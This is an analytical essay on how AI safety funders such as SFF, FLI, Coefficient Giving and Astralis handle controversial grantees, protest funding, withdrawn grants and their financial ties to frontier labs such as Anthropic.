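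The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes how SFC had meanwhile invited advice from organisations that it trusted and had recommended for funding or worked with before. Nine accepted, and SFC asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants, either giving a positive or negative opinion or abstaining, and to add any comments. Four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, the Foundation for American Innovation, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley.

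SFC says the panel's opinions were never binding, but in early messages it had told evaluators and Speculators that the panel voted on grants and could approve or veto them. Ashkie blamed confusion inside SFC about the panel's role and took responsibility for it.

If any one of nine organisations could veto a proposal, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of disliking it, the proposal would survive only 39 per cent of the time. An evaluator who had spent weeks on recommendations and believed such a veto existed would have had good reason to be angry.

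On 9 September Ashkie published an account of what had gone wrong. Manifund quotes him as saying that the process had caused "backlash from some Evaluators" and delays, and had "ultimately meant" that SFC did not facilitate some applications that evaluators had recommended. SFC also said it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

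The rule on violence covers what people say and the rule on inflaming debate covers their methods, but neither covers their aims. Tallinn still recommended more than $1 million that year for PauseAI Global, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. Most funders would accept the rule on violence. The rule on inflaming debate is much harder to apply, because SFC has to judge tone and likely effect, on which reasonable people disagree. For example, a campaigner who tells the public that AI companies may kill everyone will make some people furious, but Tallinn has said nearly the same thing to the BBC.

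SFC has not named the applicants it refused. Nothing public confirms that they include the advocacy groups missing from SFF's 2026 list. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund seems especially unlikely to be among them, because its sister charity sits on the panel.

### Advice from other grantees

SFC particularly wanted opinions from organisations active in the same area as the proposed grant, as they often know things that part-time evaluators don't. *SFF is very suboptimal* argues that evaluators lack the private information professional grantmakers have, and that SFF may not be set up to deal with adverse selection, where applicants rejected by better-informed funders tend to end up at the fund that knows least. An outside panel could help with both problems.

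But those organisations also compete for the same money. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation all appear on SFF's 2025 list, with about $2 million between them. A rival can sincerely believe that a brash newcomer will wreck its relations with Congress and also benefit if the newcomer goes away, and it may not know which of these is influencing it.

The panel's secrecy makes this harder to correct. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, SFC usually tells evaluators and Speculators how many positive and negative opinions a grant received, but only SFC's staff and the donors see who said what. This lets organisations speak freely about people they may have to work with, but an evaluator who hears of four negative opinions can't tell whether they came from the applicant's former partners or its competitors. SFC could at least say how many of the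 critics had worked with the applicant.

SFC's refusals appeared in the same year as Moskovitz's funding, so his known dislike of reputational damage may have played some part. There is no public evidence that he asked for the refusals, and SFC presents the decisions as its own. It says it takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it arranges, so it can decline to arrange them, most likely when it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit.

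If AI causes more chaos, SFC expects to refuse more AI-related grants and consult the panel more often, because it thinks more of those grants would carry serious risks. It expects to do less of both if things calm down. This is sensible for a company worried about feeding a panic, but it means SFC's support for campaign groups will be least reliable in a crisis, when they think they have the best chance of changing anything.

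By contrast, Habryka gave evaluators and donors in *Lightcone Commons* no way to block each other's grants, because he wants people who strongly disagree to criticise each other's plans and still jointly fund the work they agree on. He kept the right to refuse to process a particular grant through Lightcone's own charity or company, but the donor can then send the money directly. Nothing obvious stops Tallinn or Moskovitz from funding a grant that SFC has refused, either, but one of them would have to take it up personally.

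### The withdrawal of John Wentworth's grant

SFF announced its 2026 recommendations on 30 September, including one for the alignment theorist John Wentworth, whom it had also supported in 2025. It publicly withdrew that recommendation on 3 October.

According to Manifund, SFF said it had learned, since the announcement, of "public statements by Mr. Wentworth" that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The donors would not pay the rest of the recommended sum. SFF had already paid him an earlier Speculation Grant. His name no longer appears on the 2026 list, and he is not known to have replied publicly.

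This is the clearest case of an objection to speech alone. Wentworth's research hadn't changed in three days, and alignment theory is very far from street protest. The evaluators had presumably judged his work good enough, and SFF didn't dispute that in its notice, as quoted.

The quoted passage doesn't identify Wentworth's statements, so outsiders can't tell whether they had anything to do with violence, AI or something else. It would be unfair to Wentworth to assume that they broke the rule SFC had published in September, and unfair to SFF to assume that they were merely unpopular. Other applicants learn that some statements are unacceptable but not which ones, so a cautious researcher may say less about everything.

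The timing suggests that SFF hadn't reviewed Wentworth's public statements before announcing the grant, or that the announcement led someone to draw attention to them. The round's total fell by about $1.45 million in the two weeks after the announcement, from $64.58 million to $63.13 million. Wentworth's grant was probably no larger than that, and perhaps much smaller, because SFF warned that other details could change too.

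A public withdrawal also does more damage than a quiet rejection in August would have. Other funders will read words like "disturbing" and may avoid him without finding out what they refer to. But SFF's options were poor by then, because it had already published his name. If it had silently removed it, people would have noticed and guessed at the reason.

### Who pays for protest

Campaigners against AI development use very different methods. In November 2025, the newsletter Transformer published a guide to the differences between Stop AI, PauseAI, ControlAI and others. ControlAI mostly lobbies politicians and campaigns in the media. PauseAI organises lawful demonstrations, while members of Stop AI have been arrested for blocking OpenAI's doors. All three consider the danger extreme, so a funder that supports only ControlAI is objecting to the other groups' methods.

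PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI Global. It appealed for donations on Manifund under the line "SFF main round did us dirty!", apparently after the 2024 round. SFF's reasons aren't clear from that line. The evaluators may have disliked protest, doubted the group's plans or preferred other applicants. SFF later supported PauseAI Global, so it is unlikely to have had a fixed objection to the movement.

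After being rejected, PauseAI US could still use its appeal to try to persuade individual donors and regrantors one at a time, without any panel's approval. The same site carries an appeal from Tyler Johnston for corporate campaigns and an AI industry watchdog, with a case study on defending OpenAI's nonprofit mission. But openness to such work doesn't guarantee money for it. Manifund at one point had a would-be regrantor who specialised in advocating an AI moratorium, but was still looking for a donor to provide the budget.

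The table shows how the main funders have treated campaign groups, judging by their public behaviour. A dash means there is no clear sign.

| Funder | Signs of support | Signs of distance |
|---|---|---|
| SFF | $1,017,000 from Tallinn for PauseAI Global in 2026 | SFC blocked some recommended grants that year |
| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international halt | May decline to process a grant itself |
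| Manifund | Hosts appeals from PauseAI US and an industry watchdog | — |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Has funded Encode's campaigns; now seeks videos on the AI industry's "race-to-replace" | — |
| GTR | Has funded the AI Whistleblower Initiative | — |
| Astralis | Is looking into work on oversight of AI companies | Named grantees do policy work or field-building |
| Coefficient Giving | Wants some advocacy projects | High bar for 501(c)(4) groups; Good Ventures' limits |
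| Macroscopic | — | Refused CAIP without giving reasons |
| Schmidt Sciences | — | Its safety programme asks only for research |

SFF has the strongest record of paying for protest, even after its troubles in 2026. FLI comes next, since it pays for public pressure and does its own campaigning. Its current call for video makers also prioritizes content about escalating harms from advanced AI and the risk of losing control. Lightcone Commons may prove more tolerant than either, but it had published no list of grantees by 1 November, and although its rules allow donors to fund a protest group, a donor would still have to choose to do so.

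Schmidt's absence is weak evidence about its tolerance for confrontation, because a programme for academic science would not fund polite lobbying either. GTR's whistleblower grant is also a borderline case. Helping employees expose what their companies are doing is confrontational to a lab, but it involves no marches and offends few other people.

A fund's legal form can also affect which grants it makes. *Closing the LTFF* describes institutional limits that could have ruled out a grant to a protest group even if nobody at the fund disliked protest.

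### The Future of Life Institute and a Swedish foundation

In January 2023, Expo, a Swedish watchdog on neo-Nazism and related movements, reported that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had offered money to a far-right group, the Nya Dagbladet Foundation. FLI had made the offer but never paid the money.

In its first public statement, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said it had rejected the foundation's proposal for a media project, one of scores of proposals it received in 2022. It also asked readers not to confuse the foundation with the newspaper of the same name. Many critics found the statement defensive and thought it showed that FLI did not know what the newspaper was. FLI published a much fuller statement within days.

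Critics questioned how the proposal had got so far before anyone looked into who was behind it, and why FLI's leaders then took so long to give a clear answer. Hardly anyone argued that FLI should have made the grant. In the discussion of the *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*, one commenter thought it possible that FLI's staff found the episode stressful partly because some of the criticism seemed reasonable to them. In their place, the commenter would have been shocked at how close FLI had come to making the grant, and disappointed by the first response of its president, Max Tegmark.

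FLI therefore suffered much of the reputational damage of a bad grant without spending anything. Basic checks on an applicant's associations would have taken little effort. Several smaller funders now look for people nobody else has noticed and promise decisions within days or weeks, which leaves little time for such checks. Asking whether the project is good is also not enough. A commenter on *Lightcone Commons* claimed to have seen people with disturbed personalities apply successfully for grants, and thought funders badly underrate the skill of recognising them.

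The Swedish case resembles Wentworth's only in that the funder discovered the problem after committing itself in some form. FLI's critics objected to an organisation's political character, whereas SFF objected to one researcher's statements.

### One harmful grantee and many cautious funders

One argument for caution is that a bad grant can do far more harm than wasting money. If one grantee advocates violence, politicians may stop meeting anyone who worries about AI, and companies gain an excuse to dismiss all their critics. This harms others working on AI safety who had no say in the grant.

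Suppose a campaign will most likely do 10 units of good, but might instead end in a scandal that does the field 300 units of harm. If the chance of scandal is 2 per cent, the grant has an expected value of 3.8 units and is worth making. At 5 per cent, it does 5.5 units of harm on average. The break-even point is about 3.2 per cent, and nobody can estimate the chance of a scandal that precisely, so two careful funders with nearly the same opinion of a group could easily reach opposite decisions.

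Having many independent funders makes it more likely that a harmful project gets funded, because only one of them needs to misjudge it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Having many funders also helps good but unusual projects that most people wrongly dislike. If ten funders decide independently, a harmful project that each has a 10 per cent chance of approving has about a 65 per cent chance of being approved by at least one. For a good but strange project that each has a 20 per cent chance of approving, the figure is about 89 per cent.

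| Who has to approve | Harmful project gets money | Good but strange project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten independent funders | 65% | 89% |
| Any one of ten funders who all follow the same two advisers | 19% | 36% |
| A majority of ten independent funders | under 0.1% | under 1% |

The second row assumes that the ten funders' decisions count as only two independent judgements. This is probably more realistic than the first row, since several of those who judged CAIP seem to have listened to the same people in Washington.

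The argument for tolerance is that consensus eliminates almost all good but strange projects. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects a lot of new money from people who can sell shares after Anthropic and OpenAI go public. He thinks much of it will by default go to safe, easily explained choices or conservative regranting organisations that "make correlated mistakes" and miss weird or small opportunities. He has a financial interest in the alternative, because he has been an SFF evaluator four times and now evaluates for Lightcone Commons, which pays him a share of what he directs. He is still right about correlated mistakes, and the table shows how much they matter.

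Whether tolerance does more good than harm depends on how harmful the worst projects are and how common they are. Going from two separate judgements to ten raises a good project's chance of funding by 53 percentage points and a harmful one's by 46. If the two kinds are equally common, this helps only if a harmful project does less than about 1.2 times as much harm as a good one does good. If good projects are ten times as common, the limit rises to about 12 times. SFC seems to believe that some advocacy does far more harm than these limits allow, while Habryka evidently thinks that funders exaggerate the danger and give too little weight to what they lose by refusing projects.

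The case for tolerating applicants is strongest when a funder objects to their aims. Twenty years ago, the idea that AI could kill everyone was a strange minority opinion, and if the field had required established experts to agree, it would have funded very little of the early work. A funder that refuses people because they want to halt AI is also betting that a halt is a bad idea, and it could argue that openly.

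The case for funding a grant despite objections is weakest when the objection is to conduct such as fraud or threats. Nobody learns anything useful about AI from a grantee who intimidates people, and the victims are often others in the same small field. Even Mowshowitz, who wants more weird grants, praises SFF for shutting out people who try to game its system.

Objections to a group's methods fall between these. Protest might turn politicians against the cause or might finally get their attention, and a funder could learn something by supporting it on a small scale. Reputational risk deserves the most suspicion of the four reasons because it is the easiest to give and the hardest to check. A funder who avoids a group for fear of criticism may protect only itself, while the group loses money and the field loses the group's work.

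### Refusals nobody hears about

These cases became public for reasons that have little to do with how typical they are. SFF publishes its recommendations, so a missing name is easy to spot. Journalists wrote about FLI. PauseAI US and CAIP needed donations and had good reason to complain. Most rejected applicants keep quiet because they want to apply again next year.

In the 2026 round, SFF made 115 grants from about 200 proposals, so around 85 proposals got nothing. Evaluators have to turn down many applicants in any round, and the panel reviewed only 30 to 35 proposals. Unless SFC also refused grants without asking the panel, SFC's objections can explain at most a minority of the failures, and the true number may be quite small.

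Protest and personal scandal attract attention, so public cases probably overstate their importance and understate that of ordinary reputational caution. A grantmaker who thinks an applicant would be embarrassing can write that the project isn't a good fit, and the applicant won't know the real reason. Macroscopic and Astralis rarely need to send such rejections, because they find most of their grantees themselves and don't contact people they consider too controversial.

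## Investments, partnerships and attitudes to frontier labs

A funder can work with a frontier lab, try to influence it as a shareholder, avoid financial ties with it, or pay people to restrain it. Some funders do several of these at once. Tallinn owns shares in Anthropic, supports groups that criticise it, and is offering a prize for inspections that require cooperation from companies like Anthropic.

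### Anthropic's first investors

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in May 2021, and named Tallinn as the lead investor. The other investors it named included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which according to Manifund is a former name of Macroscopic. So the people or organisations behind four of the funders compared here were early investors in Anthropic.

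At the time, this was fairly similar to a grant to a safety group. As Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, the seven founders had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and most early employees came from the AI safety community. A donor could reasonably hope that a careful frontier company would set an example for the others.

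Many people in that community now see Anthropic very differently. On 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful AI autonomously. They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as an Anthropic researcher in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Anthropic says it is still trying to create a "race to the top", in which labs compete on safety.

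Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) credits Anthropic with making Tallinn a billionaire. He already had doubts about the investment in 2023, when he told the news site Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that creating another lab was also a form of proliferation. He owns part of Anthropic, but he now wants governments to stop all the labs from training new models, which is Anthropic's main activity.

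Even if he bought the shares for influence, they give him little formal power. *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted its founders to hold 50.1 per cent of the votes after the share sale, though each owned only about 2 per cent of the company. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Creates $166 Billion Fortune For Seven Co-Founders* confirms that they kept a majority. The seven founders, who together own about 14 per cent of the shares, can therefore outvote everyone else if they vote together.

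An early investor may still have access to a company's leaders, and a board seat gives more influence than a small block of votes. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. It is not publicly known whether he or Tallinn changed any important decision.

### Funds that invest in companies

Macroscopic makes both grants and for-profit investments in its areas of interest. So does Halcyon Futures, which helps people start organisations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. According to Manifund, Halcyon offers up to $500,000 to people changing careers and up to $3 million to new nonprofits, and invests up to $5 million in companies, and "sometimes much more". Halcyon reports that it has launched 30 organisations and companies, which have raised $500 million from others.

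The case for investing is that some safety work can pay for itself. A company that sells security software to data centres may grow faster than a charity that relies on yearly donations, and a successful investment returns money for more grants. Investing in such a company is very different from owning part of a frontier lab, but the labs may be its best customers, in which case its value depends on their spending. A company that tests models for a fee also has a reason not to upset its clients.

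It isn't clear how much of its 2021 investment in Anthropic Macroscopic still holds. Macroscopic's budget rose from $30 million in 2025 to as much as $100 million in 2026, while Anthropic's value was climbing steeply. Anthropic shares could explain part of the budget increase, but so could other investments or a decision to spend faster.

### Rules on equity and company money

Astralis has the strictest rule on donations. According to Manifund, it refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. The rule makes sense because Astralis wants to advise officials in several countries, including China, and they might reasonably stop listening if they learned that Anthropic's staff were paying for the advice.

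The rule, as Manifund describes it, doesn't mention investors, so it apparently wouldn't exclude Tallinn, who owns part of Anthropic but doesn't work there, or anyone who bought the shares in November. Astralis also ran its call for projects on middle powers with Macroscopic, one of Anthropic's first investors. That doesn't break the rule, which is about the gifts Astralis accepts, but it shows how hard it is to avoid AI wealth entirely in a field with so few donors.

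Coefficient Giving takes nearly the opposite approach. It is willing to invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, but under a policy it announced in October 2026, it will immediately donate the equity from future investments. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient invests because some of the most important safety work happens at companies, and it donates the equity immediately to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent". Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars this way before the end of 2027, though grants remain its main tool.

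Coefficient still has a small indirect financial interest in the donated shares. It is a large donor to the Against Malaria Foundation, so if the shares did very well, it could give the charity less cash and spend the savings elsewhere. This probably matters little, because the charity says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion in new funding over six years, and even a very successful investment would leave it needing more.

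A spokesperson said Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their older stake in Anthropic into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). If the nonprofit still holds the shares, a higher price means more money for causes the couple care about, so they may still have a charitable reason to want Anthropic to prosper.

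Coefficient's rule also covers what it owns but not who gives it money. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and likely one of the two main channels for the new AI fortunes. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that you don't necessarily want AI companies "regulating themselves". If those companies' executives become major clients, Coefficient will have to show that it can still fund people who want to regulate the companies.

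### Research programmes shared with the labs

AISTOF, Halcyon Futures and Schmidt Sciences back the Alignment Project alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The project is the UK AI Security Institute's pooled fund for alignment research, and OpenAI gave about a fifth of the total.

So three smaller funders were willing to pay for research alongside the AI companies whose products create the need for it. They gave up little, because the institute chose the grants. A researcher whose results embarrass OpenAI has to worry about the institute's opinion, and only indirectly about OpenAI's. The labs get some good publicity, which a critic might resent, but they also pay for research that other companies can use.

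By contributing to the fund, AISTOF and Halcyon showed that neither has a strict policy against appearing alongside a lab. Astralis's rule on donations comes closer to such a policy. Contributing doesn't show that either funder trusts the labs, because a funder could believe that OpenAI is reckless and still be glad to see it pay for alignment research.

Google DeepMind played a larger part in a 2026 call for proposals on multi-agent safety, which it ran with Schmidt Sciences, Google's charitable arm, the British research agency ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Together they offered up to $10 million for projects lasting one or two years, with one tier of grants up to $300,000 and another from $300,000 to $1 million. The call closed in August, and by 1 November Manifund had found no announcement of the winners.

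In this case a lab helped invite the research as well as pay for it. This is useful because DeepMind's researchers know which problems appear when many AI agents interact, and they are well placed to use the results. But a programme with a lab among its organisers will tend to choose problems that both sides are comfortable with, such as how agents negotiate with each other. It would be much less likely to support a study of whether DeepMind keeps its own safety promises, so somebody else will probably have to fund that.

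Staff also move between these institutions. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt's AI safety programme, left in July 2026 for the OpenAI Foundation. One job change is weak evidence of Schmidt's beliefs, but grantmakers who may later want a job at a lab or its foundation have a mild reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, an older joint effort to which both Schmidt and Tallinn contributed, is ending. It has announced no new grantees in 2026 and says its remaining money will go to narrow, urgent research projects.

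### Watchdogs, whistleblowers and videos

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list contains four grants to groups that scrutinise AI companies or put legal pressure on them.

| Recipient | Amount | How it puts pressure on labs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | $371,000 | Compares the labs' safety practices in public |
| OAISIS | $251,000 | Supports whistleblowers |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | $150,000 | Legal advocacy |
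| Legal Safety Lab | $101,000 | Legal work, from the Netherlands |

Together they come to $873,000, or about 2.5 per cent of the round. This total excludes larger grants to groups such as MIRI, Palisade and Encode, which spend part of their time criticising the labs.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures, the Main panel recommended $724,000 of the $873,000 and the Freedom panel only $149,000. This is surprising because the Freedom panel was much keener on MIRI and Encode. The Main panel's evaluators preferred infrastructure and biosecurity, but they evidently had no objection to watching the labs closely.

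A public scorecard lets employees, customers and journalists compare companies, but it works only if a company cares about coming last. Whistleblowers can reveal things no outsider would find, but they need legal protection and someone they trust. A lawsuit can force a company that has broken a law to hand over documents or change its behaviour, even if the company doesn't care about its reputation.

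OAISIS has since become the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which the German GTR fund also supports. GTR and SFF have rather different ideas about whom to fund, but both have funded help for AI company employees who want to speak out. GTR, a small fund, also supports Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so it funds both support for whistleblowers and an organization that works with the labs.

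The Future of Life Institute (FLI) pressures the AI industry as a whole. Its only open programme, the Digital Media Accelerator, pays people who make online content about AI. Since September 2026, the programme has prioritised subjects such as the industry's "race-to-replace". Creators can apply at any time, but FLI does not publish grant sizes.

The phrase "race-to-replace" implies that companies are competing to make people unnecessary. A viewer may end up wanting a law even if the video doesn't mention one. FLI seems to expect that politicians will act once enough voters are alarmed, and that voters are more likely to watch a short video than read a policy paper. Videos that blame the whole industry don't help a careful lab compete with a careless one, so someone who hopes for a race to the top would rather praise the best company than attack them all.

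Tallinn also co-founded FLI, so he has ties to a lab, a fund that pays for scrutiny of labs, and an institute that campaigns against the race between them.

### Why the inspection prize needs both approaches

Tallinn's prize for inspections between labs is hard to place on either side. It needs the labs' cooperation, but they have reasons to refuse. An inspection could expose trade secrets or an embarrassing flaw, and the benefit of safer AI goes mostly to other people.

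Outside pressure makes voluntary inspections more attractive to a lab, for example if journalists ask why it refused an inspection that its competitor accepted, or if a government is considering compulsory inspections. The groups on SFF's list could help create the press pressure. Reciprocity also helps, because two labs that inspect each other both have something to lose by abusing what they learn.

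The prize has no deadline or formal application, though people can ask SFF in advance whether an inspection would qualify. SFF will also consider grants to support planned inspections. This matters because a nonprofit arranging one would have to pay lawyers and security experts long before it could win the prize.

Tallinn's shares in Anthropic create a possible conflict of interest over the prize. He could lose money if an inspection exposed a serious flaw at Anthropic, and might make some if one exposed a flaw at OpenAI. The independent supervisors mentioned in the prize's name are therefore important, and it would be better if someone other than Tallinn decided whether an inspection involving Anthropic had earned the prize.

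### What a stake can reveal about beliefs

The table puts these ties side by side, with a dash where there is no clear public sign.

| Funder | Works with labs | Invests in AI companies | Limits its financial ties | Pays for scrutiny or pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn and SFF | Inspection prize | Early investor in Anthropic | — | Watchdogs, legal groups, PauseAI Global |
| Schmidt Sciences | Alignment Project; call with Google DeepMind | Eric Schmidt was an early investor in Anthropic | — | — |
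| Halcyon Futures | Alignment Project | New companies | — | — |
| AISTOF | Alignment Project | — | — | — |
| Macroscopic | — | Early investor in Anthropic; other investments | — | — |
| Astralis | — | — | No money from major AI companies or their staff | Looking into company oversight |
| GTR | — | — | — | Whistleblowers |
| FLI | — | — | — | Online content |
| *Coefficient Giving* | — | *Safety and biosecurity companies* | *Donates the equity* | — |

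Funders with shares in labs seem, if anything, more willing to support confrontation with labs than independent funders are. Tallinn has the best-known stake and funds protest, while Astralis, which has the strictest rule, names only grantees that do policy work or field-building. These cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a stake is a poor guide to what a funder believes.

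One innocent reason to hold lab shares is to hedge against rapid AI progress. Suppose a donor can put $10 million into a broad fund that will be worth $12 million whatever happens, or into lab shares that will be worth $20 million if AI advances quickly and $4 million if it doesn't. If both outcomes are equally likely, the two investments have the same average return. But suppose a million dollars of safety grants does 3 units of good if AI advances quickly and only 1 if it doesn't. Then the broad fund produces 24 units of good on average and the shares produce 32, because the shares are worth more when grants do more good.

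The hedge fails if AI moves so fast that grants stop helping. If grants do 0 units of good per million in the fast case, the shares lead to only 2 units and the broad fund to 6. Tallinn has to take this possibility seriously because he thinks disaster could come within years. He also has to be able to sell the shares in time.

A hedge doesn't require giving a lab any money, either. Since November, anyone has been able to buy Anthropic shares from another investor, which adds nothing to the company's budget. Tallinn's 2021 investment did fund the company's growth. Funding that growth conflicts with wanting AI to slow down, so the hope of having a safer lab at the frontier probably explains his investment better than hedging does.

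He still has a conflict of interest. If his stake were worth $1 billion, a law that cut Anthropic's value by 3.4 per cent would cost him as much as he gave in SFF's main round of 2026. Even if he means to give the whole fortune away, he could persuade himself that a profitable Anthropic is good for the world because it pays for more grants.

Tallinn's call for a moratorium counts against this, since much of Anthropic's value depends on future models. A suspicious reader could object that he would let companies keep selling their existing models, which would protect today's leaders from new competitors. As Dina notes, some critics dismiss the industry's own calls for rules on similar grounds. But a company that investors value for its growth would almost certainly lose more from a ban on training than it would gain from weaker competition.

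SFF's grants to critics are also evidence against simple capture, though the evidence would be stronger if Tallinn, rather than his evaluators, had picked the recipients. He could adjust the final amounts in 2025, so he at least let the grants stand.

Criticism of AI labs can still favour Anthropic. AI Lab Watch ranked Anthropic above its competitors, though with a low score, and a shareholder could easily tolerate that. Support for PauseAI Global is stronger evidence of a funder's independence from Anthropic, because the halt it wants would apply to Anthropic as much as to any other lab. MIRI also wants a halt.

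A funder's investments could also have subtler effects. An investor might support every general restriction on AI but find reasons to doubt the one bill that would most hurt a company he has invested in. Outsiders would need to know the size of each funder's holdings, when it bought or sold them, and whether it stepped aside from decisions about groups that target that company to check for this. A funder could publish all of this without selling any shares.

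### Donations from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's share sale could make lab employees some of the largest donors in the field. The seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Spending 1 per cent of that on AI safety each year would come to $1.1 billion, nearly twice what the smaller funders together expect to give in 2026. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

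Much of this money will go to causes other than AI safety. Nonprofits in global health and animal welfare also hope to attract it, according to AsiaOne, and one founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children. These fortunes are also on paper and can shrink. Nolan reported on 28 November that Anthropic's market value had fallen from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day to closer to $1 trillion.

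Anthropic matches ordinary employees' gifts of equity with shares of its own, which gives them an extra reason to give. This creates a problem for a group that refuses company money but accepts gifts from individuals, because part of a matched donation comes from the company. A group that watches the labs could also become a shareholder in one of them until it sells the shares.

The Next Web argues that money from founders, employees and corporate budgets all comes from the same handful of companies. This creates a shared financial risk, because a fall in AI shares would hurt all of these donors at once, but the common source matters less for control. Someone who has left Anthropic and sold their shares has little to lose by funding its critics. A current employee with most of their wealth in the company has more to lose, and a corporate budget is the least secure source because managers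 can cut it after one unwelcome report.

Lab staff may also be unusually good donors, because they know more than most people about what the labs are doing and some are very worried. If an Anthropic researcher wants to fund a campaign against the company's plans, a group that refuses the money to stay independent may only weaken itself.

Recipients have published few detailed rules on accepting money from AI companies or their employees. METR, which tests the labs' models, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. That policy covers payments for evaluations, not donations from the companies' employees. SFF's matching pledges are meant to bring in other donors, but they would do less for a grantee's independence if many of those donors worked at the same lab.

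A recipient can accept some gifts and refuse others. A watchdog with a budget of $1 million that gets $300,000 from Anthropic's staff could lose nearly a third of its income by publishing something they dislike. If it capped such gifts at 10 per cent of its budget, it would risk only $100,000. It could also name its large donors, decline the company's match and sell any shares on the day it received them. Recipients still have time to write such rules, because many of Anthropic's employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.
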